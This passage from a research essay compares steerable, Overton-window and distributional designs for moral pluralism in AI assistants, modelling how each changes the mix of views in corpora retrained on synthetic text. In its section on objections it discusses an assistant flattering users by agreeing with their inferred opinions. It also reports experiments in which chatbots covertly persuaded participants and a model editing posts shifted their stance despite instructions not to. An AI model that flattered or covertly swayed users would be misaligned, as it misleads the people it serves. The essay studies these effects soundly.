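Even with this loss, steered texts have one advantage over Overton answers, which mention D often but rarely argue for it. Steered texts argue for D at length, so they could help later models retain the ability to defend a rare view. Developers who generate steered text themselves can get this benefit without the confusion by keeping each instruction attached to its answer.

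### When people select for different things

As described earlier, if everyone selects outputs by the same preference, repeated training leaves only the outputs that score highest on it. But users of a steerable assistant want different things. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens with two preferences and no new human text.

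Each choice among K outputs works as it does with a single preference, except that preference 1, with scores r₁, makes the choice with probability q, and preference 2, with scores r₂, makes it with probability 1 − q. The next model then reproduces the distribution of selected outputs exactly. When K is very large, the share of output x changes as follows:

p(t+1)(x) = p(t)(x) × [ q e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁(t) + (1 − q) e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂(t) ]

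Z₁(t) and Z₂(t) are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the current model's outputs. Dividing by them stops a preference from gaining influence just because its scores are higher. It also gives scarce outputs a bigger boost. For example, Z₁ is small when few texts suit preference 1, so dividing by it raises the weight of each of those texts more.

The result depends on several conditions. Scores must be bounded. Each preference must have a set of outputs that it rates within a small margin ε of its best, the two sets must not overlap, and the first model must produce some of both. Outputs in neither set must lose share by at least a fixed proportion every round, so a view that neither preference favours disappears. Finally, each preference must rate the other's set clearly lower than its own. If the gap for preference 1 is Δ₁, its leakage factor is:

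κ₁ = e^(−(Δ₁ − 2ε))

The formula for κ₂ is the same with Δ₂. A leakage factor of 0.1 means that someone with that preference is at most a tenth as likely to pick a given text from the other set as one from their own. Let a be the long-run share of outputs in preference 1's set. If q is greater than κ₁ and less than 1 − κ₂, then:

(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q / (1 − κ₂)

For example, suppose 70% of the selections are made according to preference 1 and both leakage factors are 0.1. The share of the corpus's text that comes from the first set is then between 0.6/0.9, or about 67%, and 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. As leakage approaches zero, both bounds approach 70%.

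Small groups get much less protection. The update rule can be solved directly in the simplest case, where a preference rates all the texts in a set equally. With leakage of 0.1 on both sides, a preference used for less than about 9% of selections loses all its texts. If everyone else favoured A, both C at 8% and D at 2% would disappear. The bound guarantees that D survives at 2% only if its supporters favour texts for D over rival texts by a factor of more than 50. Committed activists might favour D that strongly, but someone with mild sympathy for it would not.

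The experiments show the same weakness. Falahati and colleagues repeatedly trained an image model on selected pictures of ten kinds of object. After 25 rounds, the effective number of kinds was about 3 with two equally weighted preferences and about 5.4 with five. With two preferences weighted 30% and 70%, it was barely above 1, almost as low as with a single preference and lower than the formula for well-separated preferences would suggest. They also trained a small language model for 30 rounds on answers selected for helpfulness, safety or an equal mix of the two. The mix preserved more varied wording than either preference alone. In simulations, when two preferred points on a plane were close together, the model settled on a compromise between them. Similarly, A and B might merge more easily than A and D.

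Falahati and colleagues didn't study users who steer an assistant, so applying the result to them is an inference. The people who request and publish each view would stand in for the preferences, and q would be their share of selections, regardless of their share of the population. Steering might protect rare views better than the theorem implies, because a steerable assistant can write a defence of D on request, as long as the model is still able to produce one. In the equations, D's supporters choose from the same pool as everyone else and may find nothing they like. New human text would also help preserve rare views. But the many users who accept the default would act as one large group selecting for the default view.

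### Shared and personalised assistants

Users can also steer an assistant without noticing if it adapts to each of them over time. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) compared this kind of adaptation with one model shared by everybody in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. Their mathematical model covers writing style, such as word choice and sentence structure, and explicitly excludes ideas and reasoning.

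Each writer in the model has a fixed preferred style but is also pulled towards the assistant's style with strength λ, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (complete). With a shared assistant, the difference between any two writers eventually shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. Repeatedly retraining the assistant on its users' writing changes the style that everyone drifts towards, but not how far apart they end up.

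With personalised assistants, each of which learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone, the fraction that remains is:

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

Here ρ is the proportion of the feedback that comes from the assistant's own user. If λ is 0.5, writers with a shared assistant keep half of their original differences. With personalised assistants, they keep three quarters when ρ is two thirds, and all of them when ρ is 1. In simulations with 100 writers, a measure of diversity rose from 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation.

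In a second part of the paper, writers in the model decide how far to adopt the assistant's style. Adopting it makes their writing easier to read but less distinctive. Each writer ignores how other people also benefit from the contrast between styles, so under the paper's assumptions writers never conform less than would be best for everyone, and often conform more. If people treat moral defaults in a similar way, the option to steer won't be enough to preserve a good mix of views, even if every individual choice is sensible.

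If moral views behaved like style, personalised assistants would keep people's views further apart than a shared one would. But they would do this by adapting to their users. In the equations, when ρ is 1, each assistant ends up with exactly its user's preferred style. The moral equivalent would be an assistant that always agrees with its user.

### Stereotypes, echo chambers and flattery

That prospect is one of several common objections to steerable pluralism. Critics worry that users will end up in echo chambers, where they never hear a good argument against their own outlook. The experiment with rule-based and utilitarian chatbots described earlier suggests that a user who keeps choosing one moral theory may become more committed to it. This could harm the user but help the corpus, because people who become more committed to different views will probably keep writing in favour of them.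 Steerable pluralism could also make unusual combinations of views rarer. If an assistant supplies a party's standard opinions as a package, as the simulated partisans in Bang and colleagues' study suggest it might, there could be fewer conservative vegans and fewer of their arguments.

The same controls let users ask for the best case against their own view, which a single-answer assistant doesn't reliably provide. It is unclear how often people would ask for it. A developer could add a sentence to each steered answer saying that others disagree, but a user who asked for a speech would probably delete it.

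Flattery is different because the user hasn't asked for a perspective. The assistant picks up an opinion from the conversation, or from a stored profile, and agrees with it. If it agreed with everyone, its answers would have roughly the same mix of views as its users, so the share of each view in the corpus might hardly change. But the quality of people's reasons would suffer, since each user would gain confidence without learning anything, much as in the lock-in model. Steering only on an explicit request would largely prevent this. More people would then get the default, so the developer's choice of default would matter even more.

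The evidence on simulated groups supports the stereotyping objection. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes oversimplify the people they describe, and suggest testing combinations of attributes as well as single ones. Users can avoid much of the problem by asking for an outlook instead of a type of person. For example, a model can respond to "Argue that factory farming is wrong because of the pain it causes" without claiming to know what vegetarians think. When a user does want to know what a group thinks, the answer should draw on survey results or recorded judgments rather than a label, and mention disagreement within the group.

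### Who decides which outlooks are allowed

Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may have to rule out some perspectives, such as hateful ones, and that any such list will be as subjective as the boundary of an Overton window. Excluding a view from the window removes it from every Overton answer, including those to people who had never heard of it, whereas a steerable assistant's refusal to adopt a view affects only the answers to people who would have asked for it. Those people are also the most likely to publish a defence of the view.

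Faithful steering can be a problem. The bank in Weller and Barkett's study gave applicants' sex and marital status about as much weight as their length of employment, and it also considered whether they were foreign workers. A model that copied the bank perfectly would copy any discrimination in those decisions. The models were reluctant to use such details, which counts as an error when they are measured against the bank, although many people would call it an improvement. A fidelity score can't settle that disagreement because it measures only how closely a model matches the target, not whether the target is a good one.

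Refusing every objectionable outlook would be too strict, since a historian may need to know how slaveholders defended slavery. A developer could let the assistant explain such a view with clear attribution but refuse to write propaganda for it. The boundary would still be hard to draw for views like D. Developers who set it by current popularity would repeat the problem of the Overton cut-off, and only people writing without the assistant's help would argue for the excluded view.

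## Distributional pluralism: answers in proportion to people's judgments

A distributional assistant would defend D, without being asked, in about 2 of every 100 answers about eating meat. To build one, a developer has to find out what share of people hold each view, then get a model to express each view at that rate.

### Finding out how many people hold each view

Most researchers take the figures from surveys. Pew Research Center asked Americans how much priority the government should give to increasing education spending. Of those who answered, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said the government shouldn't do it. Those four percentages are a target distribution. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used 1,506 such questions to train and test a model.

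Raw survey answers need correcting first, because some kinds of people respond more readily than others. To correct for this, *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, uses demographic weights. If a survey reached only half as many young people as it should have, each young respondent would count twice. Researchers can also compute a separate target for each group. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) obtained 4,500 targets this way from 92 questions, including some from the World Values Survey, which covers moral opinions.

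A survey only estimates how many people hold a view, and the error is largest relative to the estimate when few people hold it. If 20 of 1,000 respondents hold D, its true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 3%. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many open-ended questions have no survey figures. A developer can then collect judgments from another source, such as an advice forum, but its users may not represent the wider population.

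### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of how far a model's answers Q are from the target P is total variation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂[Q(y)/M(y)]

Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Here are both measures for three assistants that miss the target of 60% A, 30% B, 8% C and 2% D:

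| Assistant's answers | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% A | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 58% A, 32% B, 8% C, 2% D | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 62% A, 30% B, 8% C, no D | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Total variation is the same for a slight excess of B as for the complete loss of D. The Jensen-Shannon distance is five times as large when D disappears, but at 0.10 it still looks like a good score. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for missing answers. For answers with a natural order, such as Pew's four levels of priority, many researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a model more the further it misplaces probability.

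Researchers also measure the model's distribution of answers in different ways. They may read the probabilities it assigns to the options, sample many answers and count them, or ask it to state the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. The sampled answers matter most for training data because they are what people publish and companies log.

### Matching people or matching text

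The meat example has so far been based on the assumption that each of the four views is as common among people as it is in writing. In practice, writers aren't representative of the population, because campaigners write a lot and most people never publish anything about meat.

Suppose that supporters of C and D write four times as much per person as everyone else. The human text would still be 8% C and 2% D, but only about 2.2% of people would hold C and 0.5% would hold D. An assistant that matched the shares in a survey would defend D in about one answer out of 200. If half of each round's text were synthetic, D's share of the corpus would settle at about 1.3% and C's at about 5%. An assistant that matched the shares in the existing text would leave both unchanged.

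I don't think it is neutral to match either a survey or the corpus. Matching a survey gives each person equal weight but shifts the corpus away from what people write, while matching the corpus preserves the influence of whoever writes most.

A survey also records only people's verdicts. A developer can use it to decide how often a model should answer "wrong", but has to get the arguments from text that people wrote.

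### What post-training does to the proportions

The 2024 comparison by Sorensen and colleagues, described in the first section, is now mainly of historical interest, but it set the pattern for later work. In that comparison, post-training increased the distance between models' answers and people's in 23 of 24 cases, across opinion surveys from three countries and a personality questionnaire. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26, half the distance between the post-trained Gemma and American respondents.

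Newer models show the same narrowing. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. Each model answered in its own words as if it were a survey participant, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. For Qwen3-14B, total variation was 0.26 before post-training and 0.46 after. The other two pairs had similar results, even though the researchers set a high temperature to encourage varied answers from the post-trained models.

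The text predictors weren't especially good either. They scored about the same as giving every option equal probability, which would have scored 0.27, although their mistakes tended to be closer to the right answer.

Post-trained models generally did better when asked to state the percentages directly. The larger Olmo model scored 0.19 on that task, compared with 0.43 when it played participants, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.14. Post-training seems to leave models able to estimate people's views fairly well but make them worse at answering in those proportions. A developer could have the model estimate the shares, use ordinary software to pick a view at random in proportion to them, and then have the model write the answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues didn't test such a system. Their survey dates from 2019, so part of the error may reflect real changes in opinion.

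### Moral dilemmas from an advice forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on moral questions. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For example, one person had declined to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dataset has 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with a reason. A model rewrote the stories to make them harder to recognise from training data.

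The researchers asked ten models for as many judgments on each dilemma as people had given. Of the individual models, OpenAI's came closest to people's judgments, but their share of "acceptable" verdicts still differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small where people agreed but rose to about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas, because the models often gave the same verdict every time. Pooling the answers of several models reduced the average gap only to 22 points.

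The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A corpus filled with these models' advice would therefore have less variety in the reasons for each verdict, as well as in the verdicts themselves.

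To correct this, the researchers estimated how often people invoke each value on a given topic. For each judgment, they then drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. The share of mentions going to the models' ten most-used values dropped to 51.3%.

In the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. This is less impressive than it looks, because a model that tossed a coin would come within 10 points of people's judgments where they split between 50–50 and 60–40. But a coin toss would do terribly on dilemmas where people agree, so it can't explain the overall improvement. The models are no longer current. The target is also the opinion of an English-speaking forum whose members choose to judge strangers, which may differ from that of the public.

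### Training a model to match

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on a collection of more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, such as predicting one person's survey responses or writing poems in a particular form. Each training example is a description of the task followed by a series of outputs in random order, and the model learns only from predicting the outputs. To predict the first output well, it has to spread its probability over the possible answers in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also use the ones it has already seen.

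The Spectrum Tuning paper tested three models on seven datasets that weren't used in training. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower means a closer match, was 0.083 for the original text predictors, 0.228 after ordinary post-training and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Compared with the text predictors, Spectrum Tuning improved the match in 10 of 21 cases, made no clear difference in 10 and worsened it in one. It also kept more than 90% of the probability on valid answers, while the text predictors put only about half there.

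These models are, however, worse assistants. They did about as well as text predictors on standard tests, but generally worse than ordinary assistants, and they often ignored instructions such as a word limit. The researchers suggest that answering in proportion to people's judgments and being a good assistant may conflict so much that developers would need a separate model for each.

Jo's results also suggest caution. Training a small model on survey percentages reduced its average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. The improvement carried over better to more closely related topics, so a model trained on opinions about taxes might not match opinions about meat. Another model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost some of its creative ability.

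A developer can avoid retraining altogether. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model write the perspectives of people from different demographic groups, then combines the resulting predictions. Their divergence from survey answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several specialised models.

A model could match the distribution of people's verdicts perfectly and still give arguments that are too similar to one another. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this kind of narrowing in creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. They represented texts as points in a mathematical space and counted a human text as covered if a model-written text was close enough to it. Models covered 53% of the fan fiction at a temperature of 1 and 40% at a temperature of 0.3, while an equally large sample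 of other people's stories covered 89%.

The shortfall was largest for unusual texts. The stories that one model missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books, or to be written in fragments. Each model added to a pool helped less than the one before, and the pool never reached the human level. If the same is true of moral arguments, an assistant could defend C in exactly 8% of its answers and still leave out the more unusual arguments for it. The researchers tested only five fairly small open models, and none of the tasks involved moral reasoning.

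### How calibration limits drift

The strongest argument for using this design to protect training data is a theorem from Taori and Hashimoto (2022). *Data Feedback Loops* illustrates the theorem with photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always picks the most likely label will label every woman in new photographs a nurse, and its labels will make the next dataset more lopsided. A model that picks "nurse" two thirds of the time will keep the proportions as they were.

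In their model of the loop, the first corpus is entirely human. Every round adds m human texts and k model texts to everything collected so far, and the developer trains a new model on the total. The theorem follows one figure, which here could be the share of texts that support A. The calibration error, δ, is the most by which A's expected share of a model's answers can differ from its share of that model's training text. The proof has four steps:

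1. Let b be the gap between A's share of the corpus and its share of human text. A's share of the model's answers then differs from the human share by at most b + δ.
2. If the old corpus has n texts, the gap after the next round is at most [nb + k(b + δ)] / (n + m + k). The m new human texts add nothing to the gap.
3. If b is no more than kδ/m, putting that value into the formula gives kδ/m again. The gap starts at zero, so it can never exceed this limit.
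4. The model's answers can be off by a further δ, so their total drift is at most kδ/m + δ, which equals δ(m + k)/m.

If s is the synthetic share of each round's new text, the factor (m + k)/m is 1/(1 − s). With a calibration error of one percentage point, the limits are:

| Synthetic share | Factor | Most the answers can drift | Most the corpus can drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
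| 50% | 2 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 10 | 10 points | 9 points |

The 24% is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share of web pages with AI text, used here because nobody has measured the share for moral text.

These limits are realistic as well as safe, since an assistant that overstated A by one point in every round would gradually approach them. They are less reassuring for small views than for large ones. At a synthetic share of 50%, a one-point error hardly changes A's share of the corpus, but it could halve D's share and remove D from the answers altogether. The theorem doesn't help with a single-answer assistant, because it overstates A by 40 points from the start.

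The theorem concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out sampling drift. It also assumes that the model texts entering the corpus are a fair sample of the model's answers, which is false if people publish only the answers they like. Above all, it assumes that people keep asking the same questions and writing the same mix of views, whatever the assistants tell them. If assistants change what people write, the theorem limits the distance from a standard that no longer describes human text.

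A distributional assistant has some protection even then. Suppose 10,000 users hold the four views in the original shares, and a tenth of those who receive an answer they disagree with are persuaded by it. Of the 6,000 who hold A, 120 hear D and 12 switch to it. Of the 200 who hold D, 120 hear A and 12 switch to it. Switches between every other pair of views also cancel out, so the shares stay the same. A single-answer assistant would move 400 people to A and none away from it. This balance assumes that every answer is equally persuasive, that every group is equally easy to persuade, and that the assistant matches its users rather than some other population.

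Taori and Hashimoto's experiments tested image labelling, not moral views. In the first, half of a set of pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which a model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The shift was much larger for photographs of activities that the dataset associated mainly with women. About 70% of the people in these photographs were labelled female in the dataset, but the initial model labelled 90% of them female. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% when people labelled half of the new photographs.

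The researchers also had GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds, with 80% of the new text coming from the model. When software drew words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When the software searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This exceeded the limit the researchers had predicted from the first model's error. A developer who relied on the theorem would therefore need to keep measuring calibration in later models.

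### Moral advice by lottery

People who want advice may reasonably object to getting it from a random draw. In the meat example, two users who ask the same question have a 54% chance of receiving different views. That may be tolerable for a question about meat, but it is harder to defend when two people with identical facts ask whether to report a colleague. Two friends might also give different advice, but each would have reasons for it and could be asked about them later.

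Some of this inconsistency already exists. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* describes ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas as effectively random, yet the advice still influenced people. A distributional assistant's answers would at least vary by design and in known proportions.

A developer could also draw a view once for each user and keep it, so that nobody got "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday to the same question. Separate draws for separate questions could still produce an incoherent adviser that condemns wearing leather but approves of eating steak. Drawing a whole outlook, based on one real person's answers to many questions, would be better. The mix of views across users would stay the same, but each user would be stuck with a randomly chosen person's outlook.

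Each user also sees only one answer. Someone who reads "Yes, it is wrong" will probably take it as the assistant's considered opinion rather than a random draw from a distribution in which 8% of answers are "yes". Users may also not notice the answer's influence. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants were unaware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and rated it no more convincing than a control chatbot that had no effect. Even if persuasion cancels out across the population, each person who changed their mind did so because of an answer drawn at random.

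The assistant could disclose that it sampled its answer and say how many people share the view. This would be honest, but it would make the answer less useful as advice, and people who published the answer could delete the disclosure. Russo and colleagues instead tried combining several sampled sets of values into one reply. Their 100 participants found the combined replies more pluralistic than ordinary ones and about as clear and useful, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. A combined reply is an Overton answer and affects the corpus as one. The objection is much weaker when a developer uses the distributional design to generate training text, because nobody is asking for advice.

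### Prejudice, subgroups and moral change

An assistant that matches a population's judgments also matches its prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model will often give a harmful answer if many people hold it, and suggest excluding answers that fall outside a window of reasonable ones. If a prejudice accounted for 20% of answers, excluding it would increase every other answer's share by a quarter. The assistant would then no longer match the population, and whoever chose which answers to exclude would have the same power as the designer of an Overton window. Even without exclusions, a distributional assistant is safer than a single-answer one in one respect, because a prejudice held by 60% of people would appear in 60% of its answers instead of nearly all of them.

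The figures for Jains and Muslims in India showed that a model can match a total while getting every group wrong. Even a model that makes no mistakes can cause a related problem by making what different groups write more alike. Suppose a vegan forum contains a tenth of all posts about meat, and 91% of its posts condemn eating it, compared with 1% elsewhere. Overall, 10% of posts condemn it. If an assistant that used the overall proportions wrote half of the new posts in each place, 50.5% of new posts on the forum and 5.5% elsewhere would condemn eating meat. The total would still be 10%, but the difference between the forum and elsewhere would fall from 90 to 45 percentage points.

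Adapting the proportions to each community would prevent this if the model knew what those proportions were. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that text predictors shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models doubled them. A developer would therefore need real data for each group, and the least data is available for small groups.

Moral opinion also changes, and a survey records it at one moment. Suppose C rises from 8% to 20% of new human writing, half of each training round's text is synthetic, and each round's text replaces the last round's. If the assistant matches its training text, C's share of the corpus rises to 14%, 17%, then 18.5%, approaching 20%. If it matches a survey from before the change, the share stays at 14% until somebody updates the survey. A view that wasn't among the survey's options would never appear in the survey-matched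 answers.

Frequent surveys would shorten the delay, but respondents who had talked to assistants might partly repeat what the assistants had told them. Measuring calibration also cannot settle the separate moral question of whether current opinion should be preserved.

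## The designs compared on one corpus

We can use the loop equation to compare the designs on the same text. Suppose that people keep writing about meat in the original shares (60% A, 30% B, 8% C and 2% D), and that assistants write a quarter of each round's moral text, so s = 0.25. This value of s is close to the estimated share of web pages with AI text, but the shares of the views are invented. The results illustrate how the designs differ and don't predict what will happen to any real corpus.

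Each assistant adds a different mix of text:

- The single-answer assistant writes only A.
- The Overton assistant leaves out views below 5% and gives the others equal space, so A, B and C get a third each.
- The distributional assistant matches the human shares exactly.
- The steerable assistant gives A to the 80% of users who name no perspective. The other 20% ask for the four views in the human shares, so its text is 92% A, 6% B, 1.6% C and 0.4% D.

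With the Overton assistant, for example, C's share of the corpus is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 33.3% = 6% + 8.3% = 14.3%. The same calculation gives the other entries, and none of them changes after the first round.

| Assistant | A | B | C | D | Effective number of views | Distance from human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | 70% | 22.5% | 6% | 1.5% | 2.3 | 10 points |
| Overton, equal space, 5% cut-off | 53.3% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.8 | 7.2 points |
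| Distributional, exact | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 2.6 | 0 points |
| Steerable, 80% default | 68% | 24% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3 | 8 points |

The last column gives the total variation distance between each corpus and human text. By the effective number of views, the Overton corpus is the most diverse, more so than human writing. But D's share is no larger there than in the single-answer assistant's corpus, and the Overton corpus is almost as far from the human mix as the steerable one. The extra diversity comes from giving C nearly twice its human share. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to keep views in proportion or to keep them all easy to find.

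### Changing the assumptions

The Overton result depends heavily on how the assistant divides the space in its answers. Without the cut-off, D rises to 7.8% of the corpus, much as in the earlier Overton example. If the assistant keeps the cut-off but gives each remaining view space in proportion to its support, the corpus is 60.3% A, 30.2% B, 8.0% C and 1.5% D. With proportional space and no cut-off, the shares are the same as the distributional assistant's, although the Overton assistant adds summaries to the corpus rather than verdicts.

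For the steerable assistant, the default matters more than how often any one group publishes its answers. Suppose supporters of C publish their steered answers five times as often as everyone else. If every user names a perspective, the published answers are in the ratio 60 to 30 to 40 to 2, and C reaches 13.6% of the corpus. If 80% of users accept the default, C reaches only 7.9%, slightly less than its share of human text.

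A synthetic share of a quarter may also be too low for newly written text. Liu and Han cite an industry crawl of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI text. This is a raw detector figure, but it gives a reason to try a higher share. At s = 0.5, the single-answer assistant raises A to 80% and the Overton assistant raises C to 20.7%. Both cut D to 1%. The effective number of views becomes 1.9 for the single-answer corpus, 3.0 for Overton, 2.6 for distributional and 2.0 for steerable. The order of the designs stays the same, and the gaps widen.

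### A window that sustains itself

So far the Overton window has been fixed. A developer might prefer to update it every round to include the views that make up at least 5% of the corpus. This would be less responsive than it sounds, because the corpus already contains the assistant's own answers, which favour the views in the previous window.

A view outside the window appears only in human text. If its share of human text is hᵢ, its share of the corpus is (1 − s)hᵢ, so it can enter only when:

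hᵢ ≥ 5% / (1 − s)

At s = 0.25, an excluded view needs about 6.7% of human text. At s = 0.5, it needs 10%.

Each view in a window of n views also gets s/n of the corpus from the assistant. With three views and s = 0.25, that is 8.3%, which alone is above the cut-off. The view would stay in the window even if people stopped writing in favour of it.

Suppose support for D grows from 2% to 6% of human writing. Its share of the corpus is then 4.5%, and the assistant still doesn't mention it. If D reaches 7%, it enters the window, the assistant gives it a quarter of every answer, and its share of the corpus jumps to 11.5%. D could then fall back to 2% of human writing and stay in the window, because its share of the corpus would still be 7.8%. At s = 0.5, even C, with 8% of human writing, would stay in the window if it started there but would not enter otherwise.

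The effect is weaker when the window contains more views. With six views at s = 0.25, each gets only 4.2% from the assistant and needs at least 1.1% of human text to stay in the window. Proportional space removes most of the protection for included views, which would drop out when their human share fell just below 5%, but an excluded view would still need 6.7% to enter. The most direct remedy is to measure the window on text known to be human, or to poll people, instead of counting views in the mixed corpus.

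### When people adapt

Measuring human opinion separately helps less if assistants have already changed it. Suppose that after each round, the mix of views in human text moves a fraction b of the way towards the mix in the corpus. The corpus differs from human text by s(q − h), where q is the assistant's mix, so each round changes human text by:

b s (q − h)

With b = 0.1 and s = 0.25, the gap between human text and a fixed q shrinks by 2.5% per round and halves in about 27 rounds. With the single-answer assistant, A would by then make up 80% of human text and 85% of the corpus, and D would have fallen to 1% of human text. In the long run, human text would approach 100% A. With the fixed Overton window, human text would drift towards equal thirds of A, B and C, and D would disappear just as fast.

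If the users who name a perspective in each round request views in the proportions humans hold them at that point, the steerable assistant slows the shift toward 100% A but doesn't stop it. Those requests leave the proportions unchanged, while the default answers still move them toward A. The gap to 100% A halves in about 34 rounds instead of 27.

A distributional assistant that tracks current opinion adds no pull, because q always equals h. If a developer switched to it after 27 rounds of the single-answer assistant, human text would stay at 80% A, 15% B, 4% C and 1% D rather than return to its original distribution. An assistant that matched a survey from before the shift would halve the remaining gap between human text and the survey every 27 rounds, but it would also pull people back toward any views they had good reasons to abandon.

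These results all depend on b, which is a guess. At b = 0.01, the gap would take about 277 rounds to halve. The covert persuasion experiment described earlier suggests that b is low for remarks in everyday chats. It may also differ between designs, since balanced answers seem to persuade less than one-sided ones.

It matters even more whether people hold on to their original views. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, use a model in which everyone keeps a weight λ on the opinion they started with. They compare the AI to an invisible neighbour on a social network whose opinion never changes. Adapted to the corpus, their equation says that human text settles this fraction of the way from its original mix to the assistant's:

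(1 − λ)s / (λ + (1 − λ)s)

With λ = 0.3, a value from their simulations, and s = 0.25, the fraction is 37%, so the single-answer assistant would raise A to about 75% of human text. With λ = 0.9, A would stop at 61%. People then give the corpus a weight of 10%, as they do when b = 0.1, but the outcome is very different because they keep returning to their first opinion. This effect may not last for decades, though, because someone who grows up reading the mixed corpus has no earlier opinion to return to.

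Even with anchors, a small bias can grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 users in which 60% had a model edit their posts on abortion. The average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias the editing introduced in a single step. They estimated that bias from real edits by Gemma 3 12B, one of nine models they told to improve or draft posts without changing the meaning. On every topic in their main test except atheism, Gemma pushed posts towards the "in favour" side. This casts doubt on the steerable row of the table, which is based on the assumption that a requested text expresses exactly the view the user wanted.

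*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn from their neighbours and from an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. When the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights reliably brings the group closer to the truth across different social networks. Giving a minority's beliefs extra weight, as equal-space Overton answers do, can correct for the majority's dominance when the groups mix moderately, but it can overshoot when they are highly segregated. AIs trained on local or topic-specific data do better than no AI in every environment the paper considers. Everyone in the model ends up agreeing, with or without an AI, so it can't show whether moral disagreement survives. But it suggests that a weighting chosen to help a minority in one community may have a different effect in another.

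### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table counts a sentence that mentions C the same as a sentence that argues for it. Let e be how much a mention counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as an argument). C's share with the Overton assistant is then:

(6 + 8.3e) / (75 + 25e)

This is 14.3% when e = 1, 11.6% when e = 0.5 and 8% when e = 0. In the last case, the Overton assistant doesn't change the balance between the views. It only adds neutral summaries, and the later model would presumably produce more of those.

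A model that has learned to write neutral summaries may still lean to one side. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) gave 84 open-ended political prompts to a post-trained Llama model, which answered all of them with a balanced range of perspectives. The model's partisan scores had moved towards the centre but were still slightly to the right. The paper also notes that a question with only "agree" and "disagree" as options forces a model to take a side. So a successor trained on Overton answers could seem balanced in open-ended answers but still show a lean when it has to choose.

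The equation also leaves out the reasons given for each view. In the earlier example, where each view had five equally common reasons, a distributional assistant that gave the same reason every time it stated a particular view would not change the table, but it would reduce the effective number of combinations of view and reason from 12.9 to 11.6.

The equation also leaves out quality, so a careless defence of D counts as much as a careful one, although a careless one may do D's supporters more harm than good. And the list of views is fixed at four, so the equation can't measure one advantage of a steerable assistant, which can argue for a new moral idea as soon as one user describes it.

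### A direct experiment

Nobody appears to have trained later models on the answers of all three designs and then compared those models' moral views. In the closest experiments, Kovač and colleagues varied the political mix of the human text but not the kind of answer, and Falahati and colleagues varied the preferences used to select outputs.

The GPT-2 experiment by Taori and Hashimoto comes closest to comparing a distributional assistant (sampled completions) with a single-answer one (searches for the most probable completion). Besides repetition, they measured toxic language. After 13 rounds, 14.5% of sampled completions were toxic, the same as at the start, while the rate for searched completions had fallen by about three points to 11.5%. Sampling kept the rate stable, but it was below the human text's 23% from the start, so a direct experiment should compare every design with human text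 as well as with its own first round.

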